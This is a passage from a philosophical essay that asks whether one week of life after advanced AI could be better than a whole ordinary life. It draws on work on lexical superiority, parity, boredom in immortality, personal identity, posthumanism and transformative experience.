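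Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first good in a sequence is weakly superior to the last, at least one good must be weakly superior to the next. So superiority can't fade away gradually over many small steps if, as they assume, "at least as good as" is transitive and any two things can be ranked.

We can see why from a sequence of three goods: ecstasy, contentment and muzak. Suppose a century of ecstasy is better than any amount of muzak. If it is also better than any amount of contentment, there is a break between ecstasy and contentment. If it isn't, some amount of contentment, say 10,000 years, is at least as good as the century. Those 10,000 years must then be better than any amount of muzak, so there is a break between contentment and muzak. The same reasoning works for longer sequences, so somewhere in the 459 steps, enough life at one level of quality must be better than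 any amount of life at a level only 1% lower.

With strong superiority, by contrast, the first good in a sequence can be strongly superior to the last without any good being strongly superior to the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show this with three goods whose first units are worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further unit of the same good adds half as much value as the one before.

| Good | One unit | Two units | Limit for any number of units |
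|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Middle | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Worst | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One unit of the best good is worth 5, more than any amount of the worst good, so the best is strongly superior to the worst. But the best is not strongly superior to the middle good, because enough of the middle good is worth nearly 6. The middle good is not strongly superior to the worst either. Still, as the theorem requires, each good is weakly superior to the next one down, because two units of it are worth more than any amount of the next.

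In this example, one unit of the best good is worth only 2.5 times as much as one unit of the worst. So even if no amount of ordinary life could equal a post-AI week, that week might not be thousands of times as good as an ordinary one. The reason might just be that ordinary weeks add less and less value as they accumulate.

A large finite ratio avoids the problem of the break. If we start with an ordinary week and raise its quality by 1% at a time, it takes 838 steps to pass 4,174 times the original quality. At every step, a slightly longer time at the lower quality would be just as good. Supporters of the week claim therefore have a good reason not to say that post-AI life is lexically superior.

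### Ways to answer the argument

Broome objects to the form of such arguments, which he says commit the "continuum fallacy". One of his examples is Parfit's argument, in which a weak and plausible premise is supposed to imply a repugnant conclusion. Whether or not he is right, the argument needs a stronger premise than it might seem to. If we assume only that a longer life can always make up for some small loss of quality, the losses might have to shrink from 1% to 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the quality would never fall by more than about 2% in total. To get down to muzak and potatoes, we have to assume that a longer life can make up for a loss of 1% at every step.

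People who accept this assumption still have to choose between several uncomfortable positions, one of which is to accept the break. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it hard to believe in a break between pleasures of slightly different intensity, but they think superiority is easier to accept if welfare also includes goods such as achievement.

Parfit defends a break of this kind for whole populations. He imagines a series of changes in which the world loses Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice. He suggests that we might reject the change that loses Mozart even if it greatly benefits people overall. We would have to make this claim at the start of the series, because by the end the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, which is not worth much sacrifice. Parfit calls this view perfectionism, and admits that it seems to him "at times, crazy".

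Accepting a break also makes it hard to say that every drab day adds the same value. A fixed amount added often enough exceeds any finite number, so enough drab days would be worth more than the century. Parfit accepts that numbers cannot represent his view, but he thinks this is a limitation of numbers. If he is right, anyone who holds that post-AI life is lexically superior in his sense cannot also say that it is 10,000 times better.

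Another option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, as Rachels and the philosopher Larry Temkin do. They can say that each life in the sequence is better than the one before, but that the last is worse than the first. The drawback is that someone could make 459 exchanges, each for a better life, and end up with a worse life than they started with. Numbers also couldn't represent the values of the lives, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers, so there would be no value ratios. A post-AI week could still be better than an ordinary life, but we couldn't establish this by multiplying and adding.

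Parfit later argued that many comparisons of value are imprecise. He thinks five minutes of ecstasy could not be exactly 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement, because the experiences differ too much in quality. Things that differ in this way can also be "imprecisely equally good". For example, being a fairly successful writer might be neither better nor worse for you than being a doctor. The same might be true if you were a slightly more successful writer, even though the added success would clearly be better for you.

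"Not better than" is therefore not transitive when comparisons are imprecise, so Parfit can answer the spectrum argument by saying that each life in the sequence is imprecisely as good as the next, though the first is better than the last. In his example, the best lives of adults are not lexically superior to the best lives of people who stop developing at 12, which are not lexically superior to the best lives of people who stop at 11, and so on. But adult lives are lexically superior to the lives of people who stop developing as babies.

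Imprecision makes the break less sharp, but does not remove it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a similar result without assuming that any two things can be ranked. Somewhere in the sequence, no amount of the next good is better than a certain amount of the one before it. In our version, at some step even a billion times as much life would not be an improvement if its quality were 1% lower. That is hard to believe, but Parfit replies that accepting it is better than accepting the conclusion. He also warns against arguments that lead us to ignore the combined effects of many small changes, as people do when each of them adds a little to the pollution of the atmosphere.

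Fanciullo raises a different problem in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*. He imagines a vast population of people who each live for one minute, in ecstasy. Their lives are barely worth living because they are so short, but the quality of life is the same as in a population of people with long, excellent lives. The populations differ only in the number and length of lives, so imprecision can't explain why the long lives would be better. Fanciullo concludes that, on Parfit's view, enough one-minute lives would be better than the long ones.

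In a similar case within one life, a woman has one minute of ecstasy each year and sleeps without dreaming the rest of the time. A century of continuous ecstasy contains about 53 million minutes, so if she lives more than 53 million years, her life contains more ecstasy of exactly the same quality. Parfit's appeal to imprecision gives us no reason to deny that her life is better than the century.

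This case is relevant to post-AI life because people already have some wonderful moments. A post-AI week made up entirely of such moments would differ from an ordinary week partly in how many it contained, so those moments, at least, would have an exchange rate. Only experiences of a kind that ordinary people never have could be too different to compare precisely.

The last option is to accept the conclusion and prefer the oyster's life, as McTaggart did. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, subtitled "Be An Eternal Oyster", defends this choice in Crisp's case. Some people who accept similar conclusions about populations say we resist them only because we can't imagine very large numbers. Parfit agrees that people often misjudge such numbers, as when they underestimate what natural selection can do in millions of years. But he replies that we don't have to imagine a number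 to understand the belief that no number would be enough.

Accepting the conclusion avoids any break and keeps "better than" transitive. Whether the week claim is true then depends only on the size of the ratio. But the conclusion also implies that, for any post-AI life of finite length and quality, a long enough life of muzak and potatoes would be better. This is hard to accept, though the length involved is enormous. I suspect few people choosing between a century of ecstasy and 10<sup>140</sup> drab years would be confident in any intuition about the second.

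### When neither life is better

Even if neither life is lexically superior, there may be no exact exchange rate. The small-improvement argument is one way to show this. Suppose someone compares a post-AI week with an ordinary life and judges that neither is better. If the two were equally good, adding one pleasant day to the ordinary life would make it better than the week. But the ordinary life with the extra day still doesn't seem better. So the ordinary life is neither better nor worse than the week, nor equally good. Parfit's example of the writer and the doctor has the same structure.

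Philosophers disagree about what relation is left. Joseph Raz took this pattern to be the mark of incomparability, meaning that the two things cannot be ranked. Ruth Chang argues that they can instead be on a par, a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equally good. Fanciullo notes that Parfit's imprecise equality is similar to parity.

Chang's argument for parity starts from extreme cases. In Parfit's version, Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists. So composers and scientists can be compared in genius, even though it may at first seem to make no sense to ask whether Bach was a greater genius than Einstein.

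To show that Einstein and Bach themselves are comparable, Chang then imagines a series of scientists, each slightly better than the last, from a very bad one up to Einstein. Bach is comparable with the very bad scientist. If a small improvement of this kind can't make two comparable people incomparable, Bach must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Einstein. Since neither is better and they are not exactly equal, they must be on a par.

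Like the spectrum argument, this reasoning assumes that a small step can't make a dramatic difference. Someone who accepts a sudden break in the spectrum can hardly dismiss the possibility of one here. Still, the extreme cases show that two lives can differ in kind and be comparable. If the only good thing in a post-AI week were one new and very mild pleasure, a good ordinary life would clearly be better, however unfamiliar the pleasure was.

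The small-improvement argument is also less convincing when we know little about one of the options. If two sealed boxes feel about equally heavy, you still won't know which is heavier after putting a coin in one, although one may well be. Similarly, someone might hesitate between an ordinary life and a post-AI week only because they don't know how good the week would be. Adding one pleasant day is far too small a change to resolve that uncertainty. The argument works best for people who know both options well, which nobody does in this case.

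If the lives are on a par, the exchange rate might be a range. For example, a post-AI week might be better than ten ordinary years, worse than 1,000, and neither better nor worse than any length in between. An ordinary life of 80 years falls within that range, so the week claim would be false. But a week better than ten ordinary years would still be extraordinarily good, and people who make the week claim would be right about much of what they want to say.

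### A life that contains every good

We don't need an exchange rate to compare two lives if one has everything good in the other and more. Suppose a post-AI life contains at least as much friendship, love, knowledge, achievement and pleasure as an ordinary life, adds new goods, and has nothing worse in it. The post-AI life then seems better overall, even if nobody can say how much friendship a new good is worth.

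For this argument to work, the post-AI life must be at least as good in every respect, not merely no worse. Parfit points out that when comparisons are imprecise, something can be better in one way and not worse in any other without being better overall. For example, post-AI friendships might last for centuries but involve less shared hardship. If they were neither better nor worse than ordinary friendships, nor equally good, a small gain in some other respect would not necessarily make the whole life better.

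The goods also have to be compatible. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts added together, so adding something good could spoil something else. Some goods may depend on things that are bad in themselves. Kraut says many of our best experiences involve overcoming difficulties, or meeting challenges we fear may be beyond us. A life without difficulty or fear would lack these experiences, even if it had everything else.

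Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a claim about whole lives, not single weeks. Raising a child takes many years, and so do most careers and old friendships. A post-AI life might contain all of these, but a single week of it could not, unless the mind living it ran thousands of times faster than ours. So someone could be certain that a post-AI life would be better than an ordinary one and still doubt the claim about a single week.

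Post-AI life might also lose some of the goods of ordinary life. One is being needed. A doctor today may know that her patients would be worse off without her. If machines were better at every part of her job, she could still practise medicine because she enjoyed it, but her patients would lose nothing if she stopped. Another is facing real stakes. A rescuer who goes into a burning building shows less courage if doctors can repair any injury and restore anyone who dies from a backup.

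People could recreate some of this by setting themselves challenges, as climbers already do. But a challenge that someone can call off at any time is not the same as an emergency, and a person whose friends only pretend to need help is not actually needed. Some of these goods might remain, since children might still need their parents and friends might still need one another.

If some goods are lost, we have to weigh them against the gains, and incomparability becomes a serious possibility. Someone might find that neither a life of being needed nor a much longer life of new pleasures is better than the other, and that adding another century to the longer life does not change this. But a loss alone does not make two lives incomparable. If post-AI life cured every disease, deepened every friendship and took away only the satisfaction of being good at one's job, most people would probably call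 it better.

Lexical superiority could even favour the ordinary life. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention the view that no amount of trivial pleasure can make up for losing one's autonomy. If being needed were superior in this way to everything that post-AI life adds, an ordinary life with enough of it would be better than any post-AI life without it, however long. Being needed seems unlikely to be superior in this way, because many people happily retire from jobs in which others depended on them. But most retired people still have someone who needs them, so their choices don't show whether anything could make up for not being needed at all.

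## Would such a life stay worth living, and would it still be yours?

A person could stop caring about friendship, knowledge and pleasure after having them for a thousand years, or might go on caring only because they had become someone else. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would have to go wrong in one of these two ways.

His title comes from a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is the daughter of a sixteenth-century court physician who tried out an elixir of life on her. She is 342 years old and has in effect been 42 for three centuries. Nothing gives her joy any more. She refuses another dose of the elixir and dies.

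Williams thought Elina had run out of categorical desires, which give us a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He thought she had only conditional desires left, which we have if we are going to go on living but which give us no reason to do so, such as wanting a dentist to fix a tooth.

He also said you have reason to want an endless life only if it meets two conditions. The person living it must be you, and the life must be suitably related to the aims you now have in wanting to survive.

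Williams thought no endless life could meet both conditions without becoming boring. A person's character limits them to a finite range of experiences, both those they have and those they seek. Someone who keeps the same character forever will eventually have had every experience that suits it, and will end up like Elina. Someone might instead live a series of separate lives, each with a new character and no memory of the ones before. There would always be something new, but the later lives would do nothing for the aims the person began with, so the second condition fails. If being the same person requires memory, the first condition fails too.

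### Pleasures that come back

John Martin Fischer replies that Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures exhaust themselves, such as climbing a mountain to prove that you can, because there is little point in proving it again. But people return to good food, music, sex and meditation all their lives, and Fischer thinks these could give someone a reason to live forever if varied and spread out over time. The philosopher Corliss Lamont made a similar point about water, which he still loved after drinking it for sixty-two years.

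Friendship, love and music are better examples of reasons to go on living than water is, because many people say they live for them. Thirst is a conditional desire, meaning one that matters to us only if we are going to be alive, and few people would want to live another century just to drink water.

Fischer also points to projects that aim at something outside ourselves, such as curing diseases or writing novels. Other people keep creating new projects for us to take up, but he suspects that those who share Williams's worry imagine our projects as a library with a fixed number of books. Shelly Kagan worries that such novelty would not be enough. After a million years, a mathematician might meet a problem she had never solved and think, "so what?" Advanced AI might also cure diseases long before people could, so some of Fischer's projects could run out early. Friendships would presumably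 last better, because a new friend offers more than another problem to solve.

A. G. Gorman argues that even the best version of Williams's argument shows only that no one has good reason to bet on enjoying an immortal life, though some people with unusual psychological features might. That is a strong objection to an endless life with no way out. But as Bostrom notes, someone could be able to stay healthy for centuries and also to die at any age they chose. Elina had this option, since she could stop taking the elixir. Boredom still limits how much a long life can add, but people who grow tired of it lose much less if they can stop.

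### Forgetting as a remedy

Thomas Nagel could not imagine ever becoming bored with life and wondered whether Williams was just more easily bored. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side of this debate has firm grounds for its claims. In *Value in Very Long Lives* (2017), Preston Greene therefore looks for an argument that does not depend on imagining how such a life would feel.

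Greene grants that human minds might become bored over the centuries without intervention. But if mental states depend on the brain, technology that could control the brain could prevent boredom. Doctors already treat depression with drugs that alter the brain, and nobody thinks that a patient who recovers has become someone else. Williams would have to show that a person cannot survive for a very long time without becoming bored, and Greene finds no successful argument for this.

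A drug that kept people interested in anything at all might seem like another form of engineered bliss. Greene's more attractive proposal leaves the capacity for boredom alone:

1. Repetition bores us only if our experiences seem repetitive.
2. They seem repetitive only if we remember having had them before. If you have forgotten your first meal at a restaurant, the same meal at the same table can be just as exciting.
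3. Human memory is limited, and its details fade.
4. So if an experience returns only after we have forgotten the last time, a life of any length can seem free of repetition at every moment, even if the person's character never changes.

Williams imagined immortals who forget nothing, or who lose all their memories between one life and the next. Greene's immortals would remember recent years well and distant ones dimly, as we do. He suggests leaving at least a few hundred years between experiences that closely repeat each other.

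This answers the worry about how the life feels, but a pleasure that seems new might still add nothing to a life. Greene mentions Ben Bramble's view that repeated pleasures do not contribute to a person's lifetime welfare. On that view, someone who unknowingly lived through the same three centuries four times would gain little after the first time.

Greene argues that great length need not make a life worse, though he does not try to refute the idea that there is an upper limit. He imagines a life exactly like yours, except that instead of dying at the end, you enter a machine that gives you a very long period of euphoria. Anyone who says that this ruins the life has to explain how pleasure at the end could destroy the value of everything before it when death does not. The example is persuasive, but it shows only that the longer life is at least as good as the shorter one, which is a much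 weaker claim than that it is 35 times as valuable.

Samuel Scheffler objects instead that we can value things only because our time is limited. Immortal beings, he thinks, would have no concept of loss, risk or danger. Greene replies that other things can make time scarce. Immortals who cared more about the near future than the distant one would still have to choose what to do first, and they might not know that they were immortal. Small children also seem to care intensely about many things with little grasp of their own mortality. Scheffler's objection would not apply to someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years, because an accident could still kill them on any day.

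### How much boredom could take away

Williams's argument is strongest for an endless life, because any finite range of experiences must run out eventually. Greene points out that it also applies to a long enough finite life, but the argument doesn't establish how long that is. Williams's example, Elina, is a fictional character who runs out of new experiences after three centuries. Fischer doubts that three centuries would be enough to exhaust anyone's projects.

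Suppose she is typical, and everyone loses interest in life after 300 more years. At Bostrom's constant death rate, about 81% of people would live that long. If the years before then are as good as ordinary ones and the years after add nothing, a person with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would have about 270 good years on average. Such a life would still be worth about 7 times as much as 40 years, down from 35 times if the person never lost interest.

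Williams's argument barely applies to a single week, because seven days is too short to exhaust the experiences that suit a person's character. Boredom could affect the claim about a week only by lowering the value of the average week. If 270 of every 1,400 years are good and the rest are neutral, the good weeks must be worth about five times the threshold to keep the average week above it.

### Ties to a later self

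Greene's remedy involves forgetting, which weakens the ties between a person's earlier and later selves. He describes David Lewis's suggestion that Methuselah, the man in the Bible who lives for centuries, might be many people whose lives overlap. Greene answers that fading memory can preserve an indirect link. At 900 you remember being 800, at 800 you remembered being 700, and so on back to the beginning.

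Parfit used the term "psychological connectedness" for direct links between a person's mental states at different times, such as remembering an experience, keeping a belief or character trait, or satisfying an earlier desire. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links, so you can be continuous with someone you no longer remember being.

He thought that these relations give us reason to care about our own future, and that being the same person does not. He argues from a case called Division. A man's body is fatally injured, and a surgeon transplants each half of his brain into the body of one of his identical brothers, whose own brains have been destroyed except for the stems. If only one half had survived, we would say that the man had survived in that brother's body. But he can't be both survivors, so Parfit concludes that the man no longer exists. This hardly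 seems as bad as death, since each survivor has everything that would have mattered to the man if there had been only one.

McMahan builds on this idea in *Utilitarianism and Interests*. Being the same person is all or nothing, but the ties that Parfit describes come in degrees and normally weaken with time. McMahan argues that how strong an interest you have now in a future good depends on how large the good is and how closely you are tied to yourself at the time you would enjoy it. He calls this the time-relative account of interests. It explains why death is a smaller misfortune for a foetus than for a young adult, although the foetus loses more years. The foetus has almost no ties to the person who would have lived them.

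McMahan does not give a rate at which the ties weaken. Suppose they halve every 100 years. A good year that is t years away then counts for 2<sup>−t/100</sup> as much as a good year now, and the next T years together count for:

144 × (1 − 2<sup>−T/100</sup>)

By this formula, 1,400 years count as about 144, and 40 years as about 35, so the ratio between them falls from 35 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate.

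| Time for ties to halve | 1,400 years count for | 40 years count for | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 29 | 22 | 1.3 |
| 100 years | 144 | 35 | 4.1 |
| 500 years | 618 | 39 | 16 |
| They never weaken | 1,400 | 40 | 35 |

Halving every 100 years is the same as discounting the future by about 0.7% a year, much less than Bostrom's middle rate of 3%.

There is no evidence about how ties weaken over centuries, and they may not weaken at a steady rate. People's memories fade faster than their temperament or sense of humour. Someone might also think an unbroken chain of links matters in itself. If the chain provides half the weight and never weakens, while direct ties provide the rest and lose half their strength every century, the ratio is about 21.

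Technology could slow this weakening by improving memory, but people who remembered everything would lose the protection against boredom that Greene attributes to forgetting. It might be best to keep the memories that tie a person to their past, such as those of friends and promises, and forget the rest.

### Worth less, or wanted less?

The ratio of 4 might mean that the long life contains only four times the welfare, or that a person has only four times as much reason to want it now. McMahan's distinction between two senses of "worse for someone" helps separate these readings. Something is worse for you in the life-comparative sense if it makes your life as a whole less good, and in the interest-based sense if it frustrates your interests, which depend on your ties to yourself at other times.

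He illustrates the difference with a woman who does not take precautions during pregnancy and whose child is born with spina bifida. The child's life is good, but less good overall than it would have been without the condition. It also leads her to work, values, a partner and children that she would not otherwise have had. As an adult, she may therefore have no reason to regret being born with the condition. It was worse for her in the life-comparative sense, but probably not in the interest-based sense.

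The ratio of 35 compares the value of a post-AI life with that of an ordinary life, while the ratio of 4 compares how strong an interest someone has now in living each. As with discounting, caring little now about your 1,200th year doesn't make that year less enjoyable when it comes. A newborn has very weak ties to the 50-year-old it will become, but we don't conclude that being 50 will add little to its life.

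So weak ties mainly give a person less reason now to want distant years. They reduce the welfare in that person's life only if they become so weak that the later years belong to someone else, which could happen on Lewis's view. McMahan would still consider the lower ratio important, because he thinks the interest-based sense is the one that matters morally, at least for benefits.

### Reasons to stay human

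In *Humanity's End*, Nicholas Agar (2010) argues that the value of experiences is relative to a species, and that this gives us a strong reason to remain human. If he is right, a week could be wonderful for a posthuman without giving us a reason to become posthuman. He also warns that radical life extension could remove very valuable experiences from our lives. Suppose a woman loves evenings with her family, but her mind grows until she no longer enjoys them. She may find better company among other posthumans, but she will have lost something she cared about before she changed.

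In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar accepts some moderate enhancement, which keeps our abilities within or close to what is currently possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Rejecting radical enhancement would rule out most ways to reach a very large value ratio. The best life within the human range might be only a few times as good as an average one, as the survey scale suggested.

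An obvious objection to Agar's argument is that being human is no reason to stay human. It is also hard to say where humanity ends, since a person with an implant that doubled her memory might keep the same friends and tell the same jokes. The argument is most convincing when we can name an experience that would disappear and explain why nothing could replace it.

Bostrom separates the question of whether posthuman lives would be good from the question of whether it would be good for us to become posthuman. He considers three reasons it might be bad for us even if such lives would be good: we might not survive the change, we might have commitments to particular people or projects, or we might value our own way of life.

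Bostrom's response begins with a story in which you become posthuman in small steps. First your knee stops hurting and you concentrate more easily. You hear more in music and feel more warmth towards the people you love. Instead of watching television for four hours a day, you play the saxophone in a jazz band and work on a novel. Bostrom thinks your life has clearly improved by then, although your abilities are still within the human range. By your 170th birthday they are far beyond it, but you got there through changes you were glad of. As the title of his paper suggests, becoming posthuman could be like growing up, which is usually good for a child even though a small child would be bored by most of what adults enjoy.

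Bostrom's story is more convincing about the early steps than the later ones. In it, you also stop spending weekends in the pub with your old friends and find new ones who talk about things that seem more important to you. By the time you approve of this exchange, your interests have already changed. As with the spectrum from ecstasy to muzak, a series of welcome steps could lead somewhere you would have refused to go at the start. Bostrom could reply that we don't usually let our younger selves veto what we become, and that in his story the deepest attachments grow stronger.

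Bostrom also discusses the objection that becoming posthuman would be bad for us because it goes against our nature. He draws a comparison with a clover, for which it would not be good to grow into a rhododendron (quoted in a summary by Shores, 2009). But a person, unlike a clover, can want to be something else, and much of human life already consists of trying to become better at things than we naturally are.

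### A week that comes too suddenly

The week claim may not avoid these problems, even though a week that begins tomorrow leaves no time for ties to weaken gradually. If a week were thousands of times as good as an ordinary one, the person living it might have to be very different. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes becoming Mike, a happy middle-aged farmer in Iowa. Despite Mike's happiness, the writer would consider losing every trace of their former self almost as bad as death. If a procedure turned you overnight into a blissful being with none of your memories, aims or affections, that being's week would benefit you little.

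On McMahan's account, if someone has 80 ordinary years ahead and their psychological ties to their present self halve every century, those years count for about 61 years, or 3,200 weeks, once discounted for weakening ties. If a sudden transformation left only a tenth of the person's ties intact, one post-AI week would need about 32,000 times the welfare of an ordinary week to match those 80 years. If the person instead changed gradually over a century and kept half their ties, the week would need about 6,400 times the welfare, and they would also have had a century of good life in the meantime.

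McMahan thinks it would be rational to fear being tortured after losing every memory, belief and desire, if your brain stayed conscious throughout. But he thinks this continuity of consciousness alone would give you much less reason, if any, to look forward to benefits after such a transformation.

Running a mind faster could fit 80 years of experience into a week without changing the person's character, but it would probably require moving the mind to a computer. McMahan believes our concern for our own future depends on the same brain surviving and continuing to function. He thinks that if an exact replica replaced him, he would have no self-interested reason to care about its future. On Parfit's view, being replaced by the replica would be just as good as ordinary survival.

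*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who hope to become posthuman face a dilemma. They argue that a mind could be uploaded because a person is just a pattern, which a computer could continue. But Parfit held that if a person is only a pattern, survival does not matter in the way we usually think. Someone who accepts the pattern view can believe that they will live on as the uploaded mind, but then has to explain why it should matter so much that the life is theirs.

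## Can people who have never lived such a life judge it?

John Stuart Mill's rule for comparing two pleasures was to ask people who have had both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the better pleasure. Gibbs (1986) explains in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that Mill thought only experienced judges could measure pleasures, and that he relied on them to judge a pleasure's amount as well as its quality.

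*Mill's Test for Qualitative Superiority* (Lee 2002) sets out a stricter test that Mill also had. If the judges would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of another that they could enjoy, the first is superior in quality, and quantity hardly matters. The week claim requires less than Mill's stricter test, but more than a preference for a post-AI week over an ordinary one. The judges would have to prefer one post-AI week to 80 ordinary years, though they might still prefer 200 ordinary years to the week.

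Nobody can apply either test yet, because nobody has lived a post-AI week. The sender of Bostrom's letter claims to know both kinds of life, but is fictional. One day there may be real judges, such as a woman who lived 80 years before the transition and then a week after it. She could say which she would keep if she could have had only one. Her answer would be direct evidence about the week claim and would not require a neutral level or a value ratio.

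She might not be a fair judge, though, because she could have forgotten much of what she loved about her earlier life or lost the ability to enjoy it. Mill's argument has a similar problem. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied because Socrates knows both sides of the question, but it isn't obvious that Socrates knows what it is like to be a contented fool.

### Paul's argument

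The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that inexperience undermines some of our most important decisions. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* opens with the idea of becoming a vampire. You can't know what that would be like, and it would change what you care about. Her main real example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, is having a first child. The argument goes like this:

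1. Some experiences teach you what they are like, and you can't learn this in any other way. A scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room may know all the physics of colour and still not know what it is like to see red.
2. How good an experience is for you depends largely on what it is like.
3. So you can't put a value on an experience of this kind until you have had it.
4. Without that value, you can't work out the expected value of a choice that might lead to the experience. A coin toss that wins you $105 or loses you $100 has an expected value of $2.50. If heads wins you an experience you can't value, you have nothing to put in place of the $105.
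5. Some of these experiences also change your core preferences. Even if you could value the outcome, you would have to choose between the preferences you have now and the ones you would have afterwards.

Paul (2015), in *Transformative Choice*, says you can't rationally decide whether to have a child if you base the decision on what you think it would be like for you. You could still have a child for another reason, such as wanting an heir. Similarly, someone might want to live in a post-AI world just to find out what happens next, and they wouldn't need a value ratio to decide that. But the week claim is about how good the week would be for the person living it. If Paul is right, the claim may be true, but nobody alive now can put a number on the week's value.

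### Judging by similar experiences

Many philosophers think we can know more beforehand than Paul allows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their replies. Harman says that caring for a much younger sibling gives you some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Krishnamurthy makes the same point about babysitting or raising a cat. Kind thinks a person with a good enough imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Paul replies that if Harman's earlier experience was similar enough to teach her what parenthood is like, then becoming a parent would not have been transformative for her.

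Zimmerman and Ullman study how people make decisions about unfamiliar things. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes can form a reasonable expectation of a yellow one, but only because it probably won't taste wildly different. If we reason about a post-AI week in the same way, we should expect something like the best weeks people already have. This method works to the extent that the new life resembles ours, so it can hardly support a value ratio in the thousands.

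Arpaly blames our poor imaginations. Most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. People who picture a post-AI life have probably missed many details like this, some that would make the life better and some that would make it worse.

All these replies are weakest when an experience involves a new sense. A person blind from birth has no similar experience from which to imagine colour, and Bostrom expects posthumans to have capacities and emotions as new to us as colour would be to that person.

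### Testimony from people who know

Another reply is that we can learn an experience's value without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it, so it seems rational to look.

Paul answers that an authentic choice has to rest on values you assign yourself, so other people's verdicts can't replace your own. That may matter a great deal to someone deciding how to live. It matters less for comparing the value of lives, because a week can be good for someone whether or not they chose it authentically. The more serious difficulty is that nobody has lived a very long life in an advanced-AI future.

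Even if the first people to live a post-AI life were delighted with it, their reports might be weak evidence about how anyone else would feel, because they might be volunteers who had always wanted to become posthuman. In a similar case that Moss imagines, half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous.

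### Probabilities for values we cannot imagine

Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, treats the value of an experience you haven't had as one more fact to be uncertain about. You list the values it might have for you, give each a probability, and take the average weighted by those probabilities. You don't have to imagine the experience to make the list, because the possible values are numbers.

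The probabilities can come from surveys of other people. If 70% of people like you value being a parent highly and 30% value it little, you might put the chance that you would value it highly at 70%. If you then learned that the respondents had very different values from yours in everything else, you would stop relying on the survey. Pettigrew takes this to show that the choice can still be authentic, since you are using other people's answers to find out about yourself.

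No such survey exists for post-AI life. The table shows how much this matters, using invented probabilities for two people who both treat the value of an ordinary week as fixed.

| Value of a post-AI week, in ordinary weeks | Anna's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 9% | 9.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected value | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |

Anna's expected value is above the threshold of 4,174 and Ben's is well below it, only because she gives an astronomical value a 1% chance and he gives it 0.1%. Neither seems to have evidence to offer for their figure. Anna also thinks the week claim is 99% likely to be false, so her high expected value might justify taking a risk for a post-AI life, but it gives her no reason to believe the claim.

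Pettigrew also has a method for experiences that change what you value. You work out how much you value the outcome at each time in your life, then take a weighted sum of these values. Suppose you now think a week of engineered bliss is worth 2 ordinary weeks, but after living it you would say 10,000. If the weights add up to 1, the total passes the threshold only if your later opinion gets at least 42% of the weight.

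Pettigrew doesn't say what the weights should be. You could give less weight to your opinions at times when your values differ greatly from your present ones. A left-wing voter could then largely ignore the politics they might adopt in old age. But the same rule might lead someone who would love being a parent to remain childless because they currently prefer spending time with friends. Paul objects that a later version of the theory treats your future selves like other people. That version also has to put their values on a common scale, which could be very difficult if a post-AI life changed all your preferences.

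### Features known from outside

Some features of an unfamiliar life are easy to know. Sharadin points out that new parents are usually short of sleep and money, and graduate students already know what both are like. McKinnon considers people deciding whether to transition to another gender. Many of them have severe depression beforehand, which can make it rational to transition even if they can't know exactly what life will be like afterwards.

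We can judge parts of a post-AI life in this way. A life without disease also lacks the pain and fear that disease brings. If people can keep their friends and choose how to spend their days, we know something about the value of that too. By McKinnon's reasoning, even a very strange healthy life may be the better prospect for someone who is dying in pain.

But these are also the improvements whose size we can estimate, and the estimates are small, as they were for better health. Features visible from outside can make it reasonable to believe that a post-AI life would be better, but they don't suggest that one week of it would be better than a whole ordinary life.

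### The best moments people have known

Carlsmith starts from peak experiences, the best moments people have had, which he thinks practically prove that life can be at least that good. He then points out the brain's limits. It has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts, and sends signals at no more than a few hundred metres per second. He argues that if small changes in brain chemistry can greatly change how we feel, and fairly small changes in size and structure separate ants from mice and mice from humans, then much bigger changes might produce far better experiences.

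Carlsmith is right that peak experiences show how good experience can be for a moment, but they don't show that it could stay that good for a week. His comparison with physical limits makes it plausible that better experiences are possible, but it doesn't show how much better they could be. For example, a sperm whale's brain is at least five times as heavy as ours, but we wouldn't conclude from this that its life is five times as good.

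Studies of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, give some idea of how people rank such moments against the rest of their lives. In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, people at a mindfulness retreat took either psilocybin or a placebo. Four months later, 50% of the psilocybin group ranked the experience among the ten most meaningful of their lives, and 35% among the top five. Most of the placebo group compared their experience to something that happens once a month (37%), once a year (21%) or every five years (26%). In another placebo-controlled study, *The phenomenology of psilocybin’s experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects*, 13 of 39 participants (33%) ranked their psilocybin experience in the top five.

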